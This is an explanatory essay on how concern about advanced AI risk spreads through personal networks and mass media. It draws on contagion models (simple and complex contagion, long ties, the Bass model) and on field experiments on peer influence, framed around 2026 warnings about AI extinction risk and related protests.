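# How concern about advanced AI spreads: personal networks and mass media

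## What it means for a concern to spread

Concern about advanced AI is the worry that highly capable artificial intelligence could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. It is distinct from worry about jobs, privacy or misinformation, though one person may have all these worries. Sociologists use the terms diffusion and social contagion for the spread of ideas and behavior through a population. They have studied it among farmers adopting new technology, doctors prescribing new drugs and students joining protests. Much of their work compares mass media, which reach many people at once, with personal contacts, who reach a few.

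In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems act in accordance with human values, wrote in a public post that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reprinted the post. A week later, protesters gathered outside Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, to demand tougher controls on advanced AI, according to IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026). Suppose a Londoner reads Hubinger's figure, and a few days later a friend asks her to come to the next protest. The comparison between mass media and personal networks matters because the figure and the invitation may have different effects on what she thinks and what she does.

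"Thinks" and "does" are rather coarse terms. Awareness means having heard that some people consider AI a catastrophic risk. Belief means thinking that the risk is real. Importance means ranking it high among other issues, and action means making a sacrifice to address it, such as marching, donating or leaving a job. The Londoner could know the figure and find it absurd. She could accept it and still care more about her rent. She could even go to the protest because she likes her friend, without believing much about extinction. The essay *you should come to the ai protest*, an appeal to join a march past the San Francisco offices of three AI companies on July 11, 2026, warns readers that some marchers will mainly object to data centers' water use or to harm to children. A head count at such a march measures action, but it is a poor measure of belief in the risk that the organizers had in mind.

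### One source or several

Damon Centola, a sociologist who studies networks, told the magazine Undark that acquaintances are good for spreading information but that a behavior people resist needs "more than awareness". His remark rests on a distinction between two kinds of contagion.

A simple contagion spreads as a cold does. Each exposure has its own independent chance of success, and one can be enough. Suppose that hearing about AI risk from one friend persuades 10 percent of people. Out of 100 people who each hear from one friend, 10 come round and 90 do not. Now a second friend talks to everybody. If the second conversation works just like the first, it persuades 10 percent of the remaining 90, which is 9 more people, and the total is 19. In general, if each exposure succeeds with probability P, then E exposures persuade a share of

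1 − (1 − P)^E

which is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for two exposures and about 0.27 for three.

In a complex contagion, exposures from different people reinforce one another, so two together have more effect than two independent chances would. If one worried friend would persuade 10 people out of 100, two acting independently would persuade 19. If the two friends persuade 30, the additional 11 are the effect of social reinforcement. If they persuade only 12, the second friend has added less than an independent chance would, perhaps by repeating what the first had already said. Only a rate above 19 percent is evidence of complex contagion, because people with two worried friends will be more worried than people with one under simple contagion too.

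*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007), the article that popularized the term, defines it more strictly. It calls a contagion complex if a person must have contact with two or more active sources before adopting. Under that definition, one friend in the example would persuade nobody. This assumption works in a mathematical model but is hard to meet in a real population, where some people join after one invitation and others after four. The looser definition is better for measurement because an experimenter can compare an observed rate with 19 percent far more easily than show that one source is never enough.

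Centola and Macy also distinguish the number of sources from the number of exposures. Someone who meets the same sick colleague five times has had five exposures to one source, and by the formula above those five meetings do raise the odds of a cold. In a complex contagion, five conversations with one colleague do not have the same effect as conversations with several. The same distinction applies to news coverage. On September 9, 2026, a reader could find Hubinger's estimate under almost identical headlines in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and, on Fox Business, in McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Someone who read both had two exposures to one man's opinion. The next day Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that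 the researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Christiano is another source, even though his warning also reached readers through the news.

### Why one source might not be enough

Centola and Macy give four reasons why someone might need to hear something from several people: coordination, credibility, legitimacy and emotional arousal. They had strikes, fashions and medical innovations in mind, and some of the reasons fit AI risk better than others.

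Coordination matters when an act is worth more if others do it too. Three workers who strike alone can get fired. The *March to Stop Superintelligence*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is a planned march in Washington for a treaty banning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Its pledge commits signers to march only if 100,000 people sign, because small marches "can send the wrong message". At one count 1,056 people had signed. The condition means that no signer has to fear marching almost alone, but also that nobody marches until a very large number agree. The need to coordinate might keep people from acting until others join them, but it has little bearing on belief, since a person can conclude alone that AI is dangerous.

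A surprising story is more credible when it comes from several people, because a story from one person may be that person's invention. Centola and Macy cite research in which doctors were reluctant to adopt medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them. The claim that software could cause human extinction is very surprising. In Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, an Albanian-language report on a London march of November 2026, a protester named Chris grants that the fear sounds crazy and like science fiction, but adds that many experts are warning of it. Those experts were apparently strangers to Chris. So even if people need more than one source to believe in AI risk, they may not need to hear about it from more than one friend. A series of news reports, each with a different expert, might be enough, provided that readers think the experts reached their views separately.

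Legitimacy is about whether people can voice a concern without embarrassment or punishment, not whether the concern is true. Maxwell reports that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but voice fear in private. If Coxon is right, some people at the AI companies already had the belief but did not feel they could say so publicly. The piece *you should come to the ai protest* tries to remove obstacles of this kind. Its readers, many of them employees of the companies on the route, may fear for their careers, dread being photographed, or expect colleagues to call them hypocrites. It suggests that they bring coworkers and come "conditionally", because if ten attend, the story is about employees attending and not about any one of them. The piece is advocacy and does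 not test whether this advice works, but it does suggest what holds people back.

The need for legitimacy can make a contagion complex even when the act takes little effort. In *Complex contagions*, a handbook chapter, Centola describes a study by Bogdan State and Lada Adamic, two researchers at Facebook. In March 2013 the Human Rights Campaign, an American civil rights organization, asked Facebook users to replace their profile pictures with a red and pink equals sign in support of same-sex marriage. Nearly three million people did so within a week. State and Adamic compared this with the sharing of popular photos. People shared the photos after a single contact on average, but most put up the equals sign only after they had seen several friends do it. Both acts take a few clicks, but the equals sign could start a quarrel with friends who held the opposite view. *Direct and Indirect Influence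 on Likes in Social Media* (2026) describes a similar contrast between political hashtags, which needed several sources to spread, and more ordinary content, which often needed only one. By analogy, a joke about killer robots should spread more easily than a sincere statement to colleagues that AI may kill them.

Emotional arousal is the least certain of the four. The idea is that people energize one another at gatherings, and Centola gives the example of joining a protest like Black Lives Matter. This might explain why someone who went to one AI march goes to the next. It explains less about a person alone with a phone, and fear in particular seems to spread without a crowd. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, partly attributed the unexpected reach of the September 2026 warnings to the fact that "fear sells".

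People differ in how much reinforcement they need. The sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Thomas Schelling described this in the 1970s as a threshold, the number or share of a person's contacts who must adopt a behavior before that person does. The same number can be a very different share, since two protesting friends are half the circle of someone with four friends but a twentieth of the circle of someone with forty. Centola argues that a sufficient number may be enough to make a rumor credible, whereas legitimacy and coordination typically require a significant share, because every friend who stays at home also signals that the behavior is not widely accepted. The friends who have never mentioned AI may therefore discourage the Londoner from going to the protest without making Hubinger's warning less believable.

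### Ties, clusters and broadcasts

Network researchers sort relationships by closeness and by position. Strong ties join close friends and relatives, while weak ties join acquaintances, who meet less often and influence each other less. A long tie links two people who have no other contacts in common, such as a villager and a cousin in the city. Because weak ties are often long, Granovetter argued in 1973 that acquaintances are better than close friends at carrying news across a society. A person's close friends tend to know one another, so they tend to know the same things.

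Clustering is the degree to which a person's contacts also know one another. In a highly clustered group, people soon hear the same news repeatedly from different contacts. This repetition persuades people who need to hear something from several others they trust, but it is unnecessary for those who need to hear it only once.

A broadcast is one source reaching many people directly, as in a television report or a post shown to millions. It needs no chain of acquaintances, and it can make a whole country aware of a claim within a day. But it usually cannot show viewers which of their friends believe the claim, or offer to meet them in person.

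Broadcasts and friends may also work in sequence, an idea known as the two-step flow hypothesis. Paul Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed it at Columbia University in the 1940s and 1950s. Katz's review of the early research, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), describes ideas moving from radio and print to "opinion leaders", and from these leaders to "the less active sections of the population". Opinion leaders are ordinary people rather than celebrities or officials. Katz (2022), in *His Master's Voice*, recalls that the idea arose when researchers came to suspect that certain people who had swayed others were better informed about politics in the media than the people they swayed. The friend who invites the Londoner to the protest may be an opinion leader who was persuaded by following the AI news for months and is now persuading her.

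Katz thought in 1957 that the studies done by then had largely confirmed the two-step flow hypothesis while refining it. Later experiments on news coverage have put it to harder tests. The hypothesis doesn't specify how many opinion leaders a person must hear from. The second step, from opinion leaders to other people, could be simple, meaning that one well-read friend is enough, or complex, meaning that a person must hear from several.

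### Friends who agree may not have persuaded each other

Friends tend to hold similar opinions, but this does not prove that opinions pass between them, because there are at least two other explanations.

One is homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected. Two programmers who became friends at a conference may each have started worrying about AI separately, because of the interests that brought them there. In a made-up population, half the people follow technology keenly, and 30 percent of them worry about AI, compared with 5 percent of the other half. Each person has two friends, picked at random from their own half, and nobody influences anybody. A survey would still show a pattern that looks very much like contagion, with worry in 14 percent of people with no worried friend, 25 percent of those with one and 29 percent of those with two.

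The other explanation is common exposure, in which connected people change together because the same outside event reached them all. Hubinger's estimate could be such an event. News outlets reported it, and the organizers of a walkout planned for October 20, 2026 quoted him on their sign-up page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Two friends who began to worry in the same week might have persuaded each other, or they might have read the same quote separately. The spread of the equals sign on Facebook is open to the same doubt. The Supreme Court heard two cases on same-sex marriage that week, so supporters everywhere had the same reason to act at the same time, and some friends who seemed to be waiting for one another may just have logged in later.

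Knowing who changed first helps a little, since a friend who changed second cannot have caused the first friend's change. But similar people can react to the same news at different speeds, so one friend changing after another doesn't prove influence. The most reliable test is for a researcher to choose at random who hears from a friend, or from how many friends, because a person's exposure then doesn't depend on what kind of person she already was.

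## What the models predict about friends and broadcasts

If friends do influence one another, one worried friend may be enough to make someone concerned about AI, or it may take several. Sociologists, physicists and marketing researchers have built mathematical models and computer simulations of simplified populations to work out what would follow in each case. These models cannot establish how people respond to warnings about AI, but researchers can use them to find out which assumptions make close-knit circles important and what a burst of news could add.

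### Friends in a ring

Centola and Macy began with people standing in a circle, each of whom knows the two nearest people on each side. Suppose the people are numbered in order, each becomes worried about AI once two of their contacts are worried, and persons 1 and 2 are worried at the start. Person 3 knows both of them, so she becomes worried too. Person 4 knows 2 and 3 and follows, and then 5, who knows 3 and 4. The worry spreads around the circle in both directions until everyone has it, because neighbors share friends and so each new person hears from two worried people.

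If person 2 also has a long tie to person 500, on the far side of the ring, a simple contagion crosses at once and starts spreading there too. With a threshold of two, it doesn't cross, because person 500 has only one worried contact. Starting a second outbreak takes three well-placed ties. If 1 and 2 both know 500, she becomes worried, and if 2 also knows 501, then 501 has two worried contacts and the spread can continue. Centola and Macy calculate that three ties placed at random have almost no chance of lining up like this, even on a ring of 16 people.

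Replacing short ties with long ones speeds up a simple contagion but can stop a complex one. Centola and Macy hold the number of ties constant, so every long tie replaces a short one. Suppose the tie between 3 and 4 is replaced. Person 4 now has only one worried contact, person 2, and person 5 has only person 3. Neither becomes worried, and the spread stops there. Concern may still reach them from the other side of the ring, but two such gaps can cut off everybody between them.

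The ring with four contacts per person is an extreme case because it has no spare ties. Three ties connect each neighborhood to the next, and a spread with a threshold of two needs all three. If everyone has ten contacts, 15 ties connect each neighborhood to the next and 12 of them are spare, so some can become shortcuts without stopping the spread. Centola and Macy found the same pattern when they simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each with eight contacts. With a threshold of two, a moderate number of random ties made the spread faster, but it collapsed once random ties made up more than about 10 percent of the total. With a threshold of three, the limit was about 3 percent. At every setting, each spread reached either at least 99 percent of people or less than 1 percent.

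They also gave a few people far more contacts than the rest. This did not restore the spread, because a very well-connected person is still only one source. A famous researcher who warns about AI can therefore make thousands of people aware of the danger without giving any of them the second source they need. Well-connected people may even adopt late. For example, a manager who knows everybody hears of an innovation early but also sees many colleagues doing without it.

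### When one friend is sometimes enough

On the ring, a person with only one worried contact never becomes worried. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) used a model in which two adopting contacts are always enough to make a person adopt, but one contact also has a small chance of doing so in each round. They kept everyone's ties to the two people next to them and replaced the others with random ties.

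Without the small chance, worry soon stops spreading on this network. With it, worry spreads along the ring one neighbor at a time. As the stretch of worried people grows, more random ties lead out of it, and eventually two of them lead to the same distant person. She becomes worried, and a new stretch can start growing around her. On the original clustered ring, the time for everyone to become worried grows in proportion to the population. On the rewired ring it grows roughly with the square root of the population, so a population 100 times larger takes only about 10 times as long.

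Eckles and colleagues then ran the model on records of real networks: villages in China, India and Uganda, and Facebook friendships at 40 American colleges. A person with one adopting contact had a 5 percent chance of adopting. In all five sets of networks, moving a tenth of the ties at random shortened the average time to reach 90 percent of the people. In the Chinese villages, adding 10 percent more ties at random worked better than adding 25 percent more ties between friends of friends.

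With a 5 percent chance in each round, a person with one worried friend has a 64 percent chance of becoming worried within 20 rounds. But the direction of the result on the real networks stayed the same when the chance was only 0.1 percent per round. On the ring, a small enough chance reverses the result, and long ties slow the spread again.

How long people stay converted also matters. Centola and Macy had tried a version with random adoption and still found that long ties did harm. Eckles and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that people in that version reconsidered in every round, so someone who had adopted after one contact usually gave up again. For long ties to help, a person persuaded by a single friend has to stay worried long enough to become someone else's second worried friend. A change of belief may well last that long, but a decision to join one march does not.

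### Reach against reinforcement

*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) combines the two results in one model. Each exposure to a behavior has a base chance of leading a person to adopt it, and that chance rises once the person has met a certain number of different adopters. Random ties help the behavior reach more people, while clustered ties give more of those people the higher chance of adopting it.

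In one of their examples, everyone has six contacts, the reinforced rate starts with the third adopter a person meets, and three people start the spread. On a random network, those three reach 14 new people, each of whom has met one adopter. On a clustered ring they reach only six, but two of the six have met all three adopters. If the base rate is 10 percent, the random network gains 1.4 adopters on average in the first round. The ring gains about 1.3 if the reinforced rate is 20 percent and about 1.8 if it is 50 percent.

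Wan and colleagues simulated the whole range of base and reinforced rates. When both rates are low, the behavior dies out on either network. Across much of the remaining range, it reaches most people on both networks, but spreads faster on the random one. Clustered networks spread the behavior better only when the base rate is close to zero and the reinforced rate is high. Even under the conditions most favorable to clustering, clustered networks reached an additional 5 percent of the population in only 22 percent of the combinations.

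The 22 percent is a share of possible combinations, and real behaviors may not be spread evenly among them. Wan and colleagues argue that most real behaviors fall outside the region where clustering helps. Clustering helped only when the reinforced rate was at least 1.9 times the base rate. Earlier studies of influence between friends seldom found a ratio above two, though a field experiment with mobile data coupons in Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, found a larger increase.

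The result depends heavily on how long adopters influence others. On a random network, a behavior keeps spreading, even without reinforcement, if each adopter converts at least one more person on average. Someone with ten contacts who got the behavior from one of them has nine left to convert. If she influences them for a single round, the base rate, meaning her chance of converting each contact in a round, has to exceed one in nine, or 11 percent. If she influences them for five rounds, 2.3 percent is enough. A friend who brings up AI every few weeks for a year can therefore spread worry through loose acquaintances even if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. Someone who signs up for a protest has much less time to influence her friends, and few people may sign up on one friend's word, so tight clusters of friends should matter more for protest than for worry.

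Long ties may also work in only one direction. Suppose two colleagues at an AI company both know the same schoolteacher, and each person needs two worried contacts to become worried. If both colleagues are worried, the teacher can become worried too, but if she is worried first, each colleague has only one worried contact. Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, found such asymmetries throughout simulated and real networks, including when they allowed some adoption below the threshold. The more reinforcement a behavior needed, the more often it could cross between groups in only one direction. It also tended to spread from people with few ties to people with many.

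### Beliefs that hold each other in place

All these models give each person a threshold without explaining where it comes from. In *Weighted Belief Networks Unify Simple and Complex Contagion Dynamics*, Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn (2023) derive something like a threshold from how a person's beliefs fit together. Their example is a tennis fan who admires Roger Federer, hates match fixing, and hears an accusation that Federer has fixed matches. The fan must reject the accusation or think less of Federer.

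A belief in this model is a positive or negative link between two ideas, and three linked ideas form a triangle. The triangle is stable if the product of its three signs is positive, and the beliefs clash if the product is negative. For example, an engineer might think that AI is good (plus), that catastrophe is bad (minus), and that AI will not lead to catastrophe (minus). The product is positive, so her beliefs are stable, and accepting a friend's warning would make them clash. Her brother thinks that AI is bad (minus), agrees with her about catastrophe (minus), and has never connected AI with it (minus). The product is negative, so his beliefs clash, and accepting the same warning would make them stable.

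In the simulation, one person hears beliefs at random from 39 contacts whose own beliefs stay fixed. Each belief she hears pulls hers toward it, and her beliefs also tend toward consistency with one another. If her beliefs clash at the start, the first few contacts who offer a consistent alternative have a large effect and each additional one adds less, as in a simple contagion. If her beliefs are stable at the start, a few dissenting contacts have hardly any effect, but her chance of changing climbs steeply as their number grows, as in a complex contagion.

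If people work this way, the same warning about AI can spread as a simple contagion among those who already distrust technology companies and as a complex contagion among those who admire them. The idea has not been tested on people here, and real opinions involve more than three links, but it is useful because it directs attention to the listener rather than the message. *Competing contagion processes* (2017) makes the related assumption that some people adopt more easily than others, and finds that they can set off a complex contagion among the rest.

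### News and word of mouth

So far every worried person has caught the worry from someone they know. The best-known model that includes mass media comes from marketing. Frank Bass introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) to predict first purchases of household goods, and it gave good predictions of when sales of eleven such products had peaked. If F is the share of people who have adopted so far, the speed at which F grows is

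dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The last factor, 1 − F, is the share who have yet to adopt. Each of them adopts at a rate with two parts. The number p stands for outside influence, such as news and advertising, and stays constant. The number q stands for the strength of word of mouth, whose effect grows with the share who have already adopted.

The balance between p and q determines the shape of the curve. If q is zero, the solution is F = 1 − e^(−pt), so adoption is fastest at the start and slows as fewer people remain to adopt. If p is tiny and q is large, the curve is S-shaped. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to talk to, then speeds up, and slows again when few people are left to adopt. The table compares two made-up cases, with time in weeks.

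| Week | Mostly news (p = 0.05, q = 0) | Mostly word of mouth (p = 0.001, q = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 1% |
| 10 | 39% | 6% |
| 20 | 63% | 58% |
| 30 | 78% | 97% |

In the word-of-mouth case, new adoptions peak in week 19, when about half the population has adopted. Someone who looked only at the first ten weeks would conclude that news was far more powerful than word of mouth, but someone who looked at week 30 would conclude the opposite.

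Coverage of AI risk varies over time. The warnings of September 2026 came in a burst, which the Bass model represents as a temporary rise in p. Without word of mouth, adoption stops when the coverage stops. If q is 0.3, a burst that raises adoption from 1 percent to 10 percent achieves what word of mouth alone would have achieved in about eight weeks. Adoption then happens sooner, but its final level is the same.

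That conclusion depends on word of mouth being a simple contagion, as it is in the Bass model. In that model, twice as many adopters have twice the influence, and everyone meets everyone else equally often. It has no friendships, and so no clusters or thresholds.

### A broadcast that seeds a complex contagion

Imagine instead that everyone has 10 friends and needs two adopters among them. A television report persuades some viewers directly, scattered at random through the population. If the share it persuades is f, the chance that a given person has at least two adopting friends is

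1 − (1 − f)^10 − 10f(1 − f)^9

The two terms after the 1 are the chance of having no adopting friends and the chance of having exactly one. If the report persuades 1 percent of people, only 0.4 percent of the population has two or more adopting friends. If it persuades 10 percent, the figure is 26 percent. So when the report directly persuades ten times as many people, there are about 60 times as many people whose friends can convert them.

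Further spread depends on how willing those people are to join. If half the population would join once two friends had, the other half never would, and each person's friends are a random sample, the 1 percent broadcast stalls at about 1.4 percent. The 10 percent broadcast grows to 22 percent after one round and 41 percent after two, then levels off near 55 percent, when nearly everyone who is willing has joined. If everybody were willing, even the 1 percent broadcast would eventually take over, but it would need eight rounds to pass half the population, compared with two for the 10 percent broadcast. A broadcast may therefore determine whether a complex contagion happens at all, while it only makes a simple one happen sooner.

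Random ties can help a complex contagion here, though they ruined it on the ring, because the spread starts differently. On the ring, it begins in one place, and two random ties from there rarely lead to the same person. After a broadcast there are adopters everywhere, so a person's scattered friends may well include two of them. Centola and Macy also note that random ties help a contagion more the further it has already spread. *Competition between simple and complex contagion on temporal networks* (2024) describes the same order in mixed spreads, where adoptions that need one contact come first and trigger those that need several.

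A small broadcast can also do better if it persuades people who know one another. If the 1 percent it persuades all belong to a community that makes up a tenth of the population, and members of that community have all their friends inside it, then 10 percent of the community has adopted. As a result, 26 percent of its members have at least two adopting friends. That is 2.6 percent of the whole population, instead of 0.4 percent. News about AI that appeals mainly to people in the technology industry would have this advantage, but it might not spread beyond the industry.

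This calculation depends on the share of people whose friends can see that they have adopted the belief or behavior. A report may persuade a tenth of viewers that a 10 percent chance of extinction is plausible, but if most of them keep it to themselves, their friends won't see them as adopters. The same report may lead only one viewer in a thousand to march, which is far too few to spread marching among people who each have 10 scattered friends and join only after two of them do.

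### Why adoption curves reveal so little

Researchers usually can't tell the type of contagion from a curve showing the share of people worried about AI over time. Intuitively, a complex contagion should accelerate, since each new adopter makes the next ones easier to win over, but when Lee and colleagues tested this in the appendix to their paper, it usually didn't hold.

In one simulation, a behavior spread through a random network of people with 20 contacts each, with the conditions set so that each early adopter would convert 1.2 others on average. Without social reinforcement, adoption grew exponentially and then leveled off. With moderate reinforcement, the curve looked much the same. Growth became visibly faster than exponential only when reinforcement was very strong.

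In the ten-friends example, when 1 percent of people have adopted, about 9 percent of the population has exactly one adopting friend and 0.4 percent has two or more. Reinforcement can therefore affect very few people, and early adoption grows as it would in a simple contagion. If the behavior is very contagious, reinforcement also changes little once adoption is common, because most people would have adopted without it. Exponential growth therefore doesn't rule out reinforcement between friends.

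A sudden rise doesn't show whether concern spread through friends or broadcasts. In threshold models, concern can cascade abruptly through personal networks, but a news event that reaches everyone on the same evening can also cause a sudden rise. If the share of people who tell pollsters they fear AI jumped after September 2026, either explanation could fit.

Researchers can distinguish these mechanisms better with data on individuals. In *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view*, Andres, Ódor and colleagues (2024) simulated people who adopted by simple contagion, by threshold, or spontaneously, with spontaneous adoption representing the effect of news and advertising. They then tried to infer each person's mechanism from when that person and their contacts adopted. On random networks, when they knew the simulation's settings, they classified 87 percent of cases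 correctly, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The method did worst when both kinds of contagion spread fast, since almost everyone then adopts right after their first contact does. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) also reports some success with a single observed spread, using the pattern of who adopts near whom. Both methods require data on who is connected to whom and when each person adopted, which ordinary opinion polls don't record.

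## Experiments on influence between friends

None of the main experiments on influence between friends concerns AI. The people in them registered for a website, redeemed a coupon, voted, or changed how they cared for a newborn. But in most of them, researchers randomly assigned who would hear from a friend or how people were linked, so homophily and common exposure probably don't explain the results.

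### Networks of strangers

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested the prediction that clustered networks spread a complex contagion better than random ones. Centola recruited 1,528 people through health websites and assigned each of them six or eight "health buddies", who were strangers with anonymous profiles. Participants could not write to their buddies. Whenever someone registered for a new online health forum, that person's buddies received an email inviting them to register too. Nobody outside the experiment could see the forum, so these emails were the only encouragement anyone had to join.

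Each of the six trials had two networks of equal size (98 to 144 people). In one network, a person's buddies were often buddies with each other, and in the other they were not. Centola randomly assigned people to the networks, started each spread with one person, and let it run for three weeks.

On average, 54 percent of the people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38 percent in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast. A simple contagion should have done better in the random networks. Receiving more emails also seemed to make people more likely to return to the forum after registering. Fewer than 15 percent of those who registered after one email came back, compared with more than 30 percent after two and 40 percent after three.

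The evidence on the number of emails is weaker than the evidence on the networks. People were randomly assigned to a network, but not to a number of buddies who had already registered, and someone who registered after a single email may just have been quick to click on things. The networks were also small. In the models of long ties, shortcuts become more useful as the population grows, so a clustered network that does better among 128 people might do worse among 128,000. And because the buddies were anonymous, participants could take their emails as a sign that the forum was worth a look, but had no reason to worry about what a friend would think.

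### One friend or two

Real friendships are harder to experiment on, because a researcher cannot order somebody's friends to do something. In a peer encouragement design, the researcher encourages randomly chosen people to do something and then observes their friends. Suppose the organizers of an AI march send a reminder to a random half of their members, and each member has one friend outside the group. Attendance is 10 percentage points higher among reminded members and 0.5 points higher among their friends. If the reminder affected those friends only by getting members to attend, then a member's attendance raised the friend's chance of going by 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 points. If reminded members who stayed at home also talked about the march, this estimate is too high.

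Lee and colleagues used this design to study how a coupon for mobile data spread between phone customers. They picked customers at random, encouraged them to share the coupon, and followed 2.5 million people who had exchanged calls or texts with the customers in the study. Some of these people knew one encouraged customer and some knew two. People were not automatically notified when a friend used the coupon, so they learned of it only if the friend mentioned it.

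Among people with no adopting friend, about 1 in 1,000 redeemed a coupon within a week. One adopting friend raised that chance by 1 point. Two friends with independent chances would have raised it by

1 − 0.99² = 2 points

but Lee and colleagues estimate that two friends raised it by 6 points. Out of 1,000 people with two adopting friends, then, about 60 redeemed the coupon because of them, where independent chances would give 20. The other 40 are the effect of social reinforcement. It is as though each friend became three times as persuasive once there were two of them.

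Few people had two adopting friends, so the 6-point estimate is uncertain, but its plausible range, about 3.6 to 8.4, is entirely above 2. In an earlier analysis, *Complex Contagion in Viral Marketing*, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2022) estimated that a second adopting friend increased adoption fourfold. If each friend's influence were independent, adoption would slightly less than double. This is the most direct evidence of complex contagion among people who already knew each other. Of the thirteen studies Lee and colleagues survey, they list only their own as having randomized the number of exposures.

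Friends were more influential when they had more contacts in common. On average, both people in a pair knew about 2 percent of their combined contacts. Encouraging one friend had no detectable effect when the pair had no contacts in common. At the average overlap, encouraging one friend raised redemption by roughly 0.07 points and encouraging two raised it by roughly 0.33. These figures are far smaller than the 1 and 6 points because most encouraged customers never redeemed a coupon. The coupon may also have traveled through the shared contacts, but there were fewer than three per pair, too few to account for the difference. Lee and colleagues think it more likely that people with many contacts in common are closer.

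Reinforcement this strong is hard to bring about on purpose. Only 2.2 percent of the people in the study had ties to both customers in a chosen pair. Even then, if each customer has a 10 percent chance of redeeming the coupon, both will redeem it only 1 percent of the time. Some customers posted their codes to an online community, and strangers used four of these codes 10 to 50 times as often as the others. The researchers had to remove those four from the analysis. For a cheap and useful offer, one public post could lead to more redemptions than sharing with friends did, even though friends reinforced one another.

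### A message with faces

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports a much larger experiment, run on November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. The researchers divided the American adults who opened Facebook that day into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of the page that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and photos of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 saw the same message without the photos, and about 613,000 saw no message. For 6.3 million users, the researchers could check public records to see who had voted.

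Turnout was the same among people who saw the plain message as among people who saw no message, and 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces. The plain message went to a much smaller group, so its true effect could be up to about half a point in either direction, but a direct comparison of the two messages also showed higher turnout with the faces.

Most of the additional votes came from people whose friends had seen the message. Bond and colleagues counted two users as close friends if they interacted on the site more than 80 percent of pairs did, which gave the average user about 10 close friends and 139 others. Each close friend who received the message with faces raised a person's chance of voting by 0.22 percentage points. Other friends had no detectable effect on voting, though they slightly raised the chance that someone would click "I Voted". Bond and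 colleagues estimate that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends. They suspect some of this influence happened in person, between people who would have met that day anyway.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale at the 2012 presidential election and found smaller effects. The message raised turnout by 0.24 points, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.44, and each close friend who was shown a banner at the top of the page added about 0.10 points. Another version appeared as an ordinary news feed story saying that a friend had voted, and its effect did not spread to close friends. These effects are barely distinguishable from zero even with records on 15 million people, but the results from both elections suggest that close friends are the main channel.

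Neither experiment tested complex contagion. The researchers estimated an average effect per close friend, but did not vary how many of a person's friends received the message to see whether two had more than twice the effect of one. The comparison between the plain message and the one with faces is more relevant to the difference between broadcasts and friends, because the same words had an effect only when familiar people appeared beside them. But most Americans already know about elections and think voting is good. A friend's face may remind them of a duty they accept, which is easier than persuading them that AI could kill them.

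### Likes and hashtags

Some experiments study things people do on social media in a second or two. Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016), in *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs*, studied the effect of getting more likes and comments from friends. For three weeks in 2012 they varied how 48.9 million Facebook users' posts looked to their friends. For example, some friends saw an open comment box, while others had to click to get one. These changes raised the number of likes and comments a user received by 0.2 to 1.3 percent, which was enough to estimate the effect of receiving them. A user who received 10 percent more likes and comments gave about 1.1 percent more to others and wrote 0.7 percent more posts.

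The three researchers then analyzed the same data as if there had been no experiment, comparing users who got a lot of feedback with users who got little. This method gave effects four to six times as large as the experimental ones for posting and for feedback to others, and it underestimated the effect on replies to comments on a user's own posts. Ordinary surveys of whether people have friends who worry about AI are unlikely to be more accurate, because Facebook's records are about as detailed as records of friendship get and the analysis adjusted for how active people had been.

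The same difficulty affects a 2017 Twitter experiment by Mønsted and colleagues, who used automated accounts to spread hashtags. They reported that a model of complex contagion matched users' behavior better than a model of simple contagion. But Eckles and colleagues point out in their paper on long ties that the experiment was not randomized. People who saw a hashtag from four of the accounts may have used Twitter more than those who saw it from one, and heavier users share more hashtags anyway.

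### Two years in Honduran villages

In *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, Airoldi and Christakis (2024) studied 24,702 people in 176 isolated villages in western Honduras. For 22 months, health workers visited selected households monthly and taught them about pregnancy, birth and small children, including how to treat diarrhea with zinc and why to breastfeed right after birth. The researchers randomly assigned the share of households in each village that received visits, from none to all. Afterwards, they surveyed everyone, including people in households that received no visits, on 117 items of knowledge, attitudes and practices.

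Eighteen of the 117 outcomes spread detectably to households that received no visits. Knowledge spread more readily than practices, and whatever visited households adopted easily also spread more easily to the others. Some effects reached the friends of a visited person's friends. The share of a village that had to receive visits before the rest changed varied by outcome.

Airoldi and Christakis also compared two ways of choosing which households to visit. In some villages, workers visited households picked at random. In others, they started from a random household but visited one of its friends instead. People's friends have more friends than they do, on average, because someone with many friends appears on many people's lists of friends. Visiting friends let the program achieve the same uptake across the village with fewer households.

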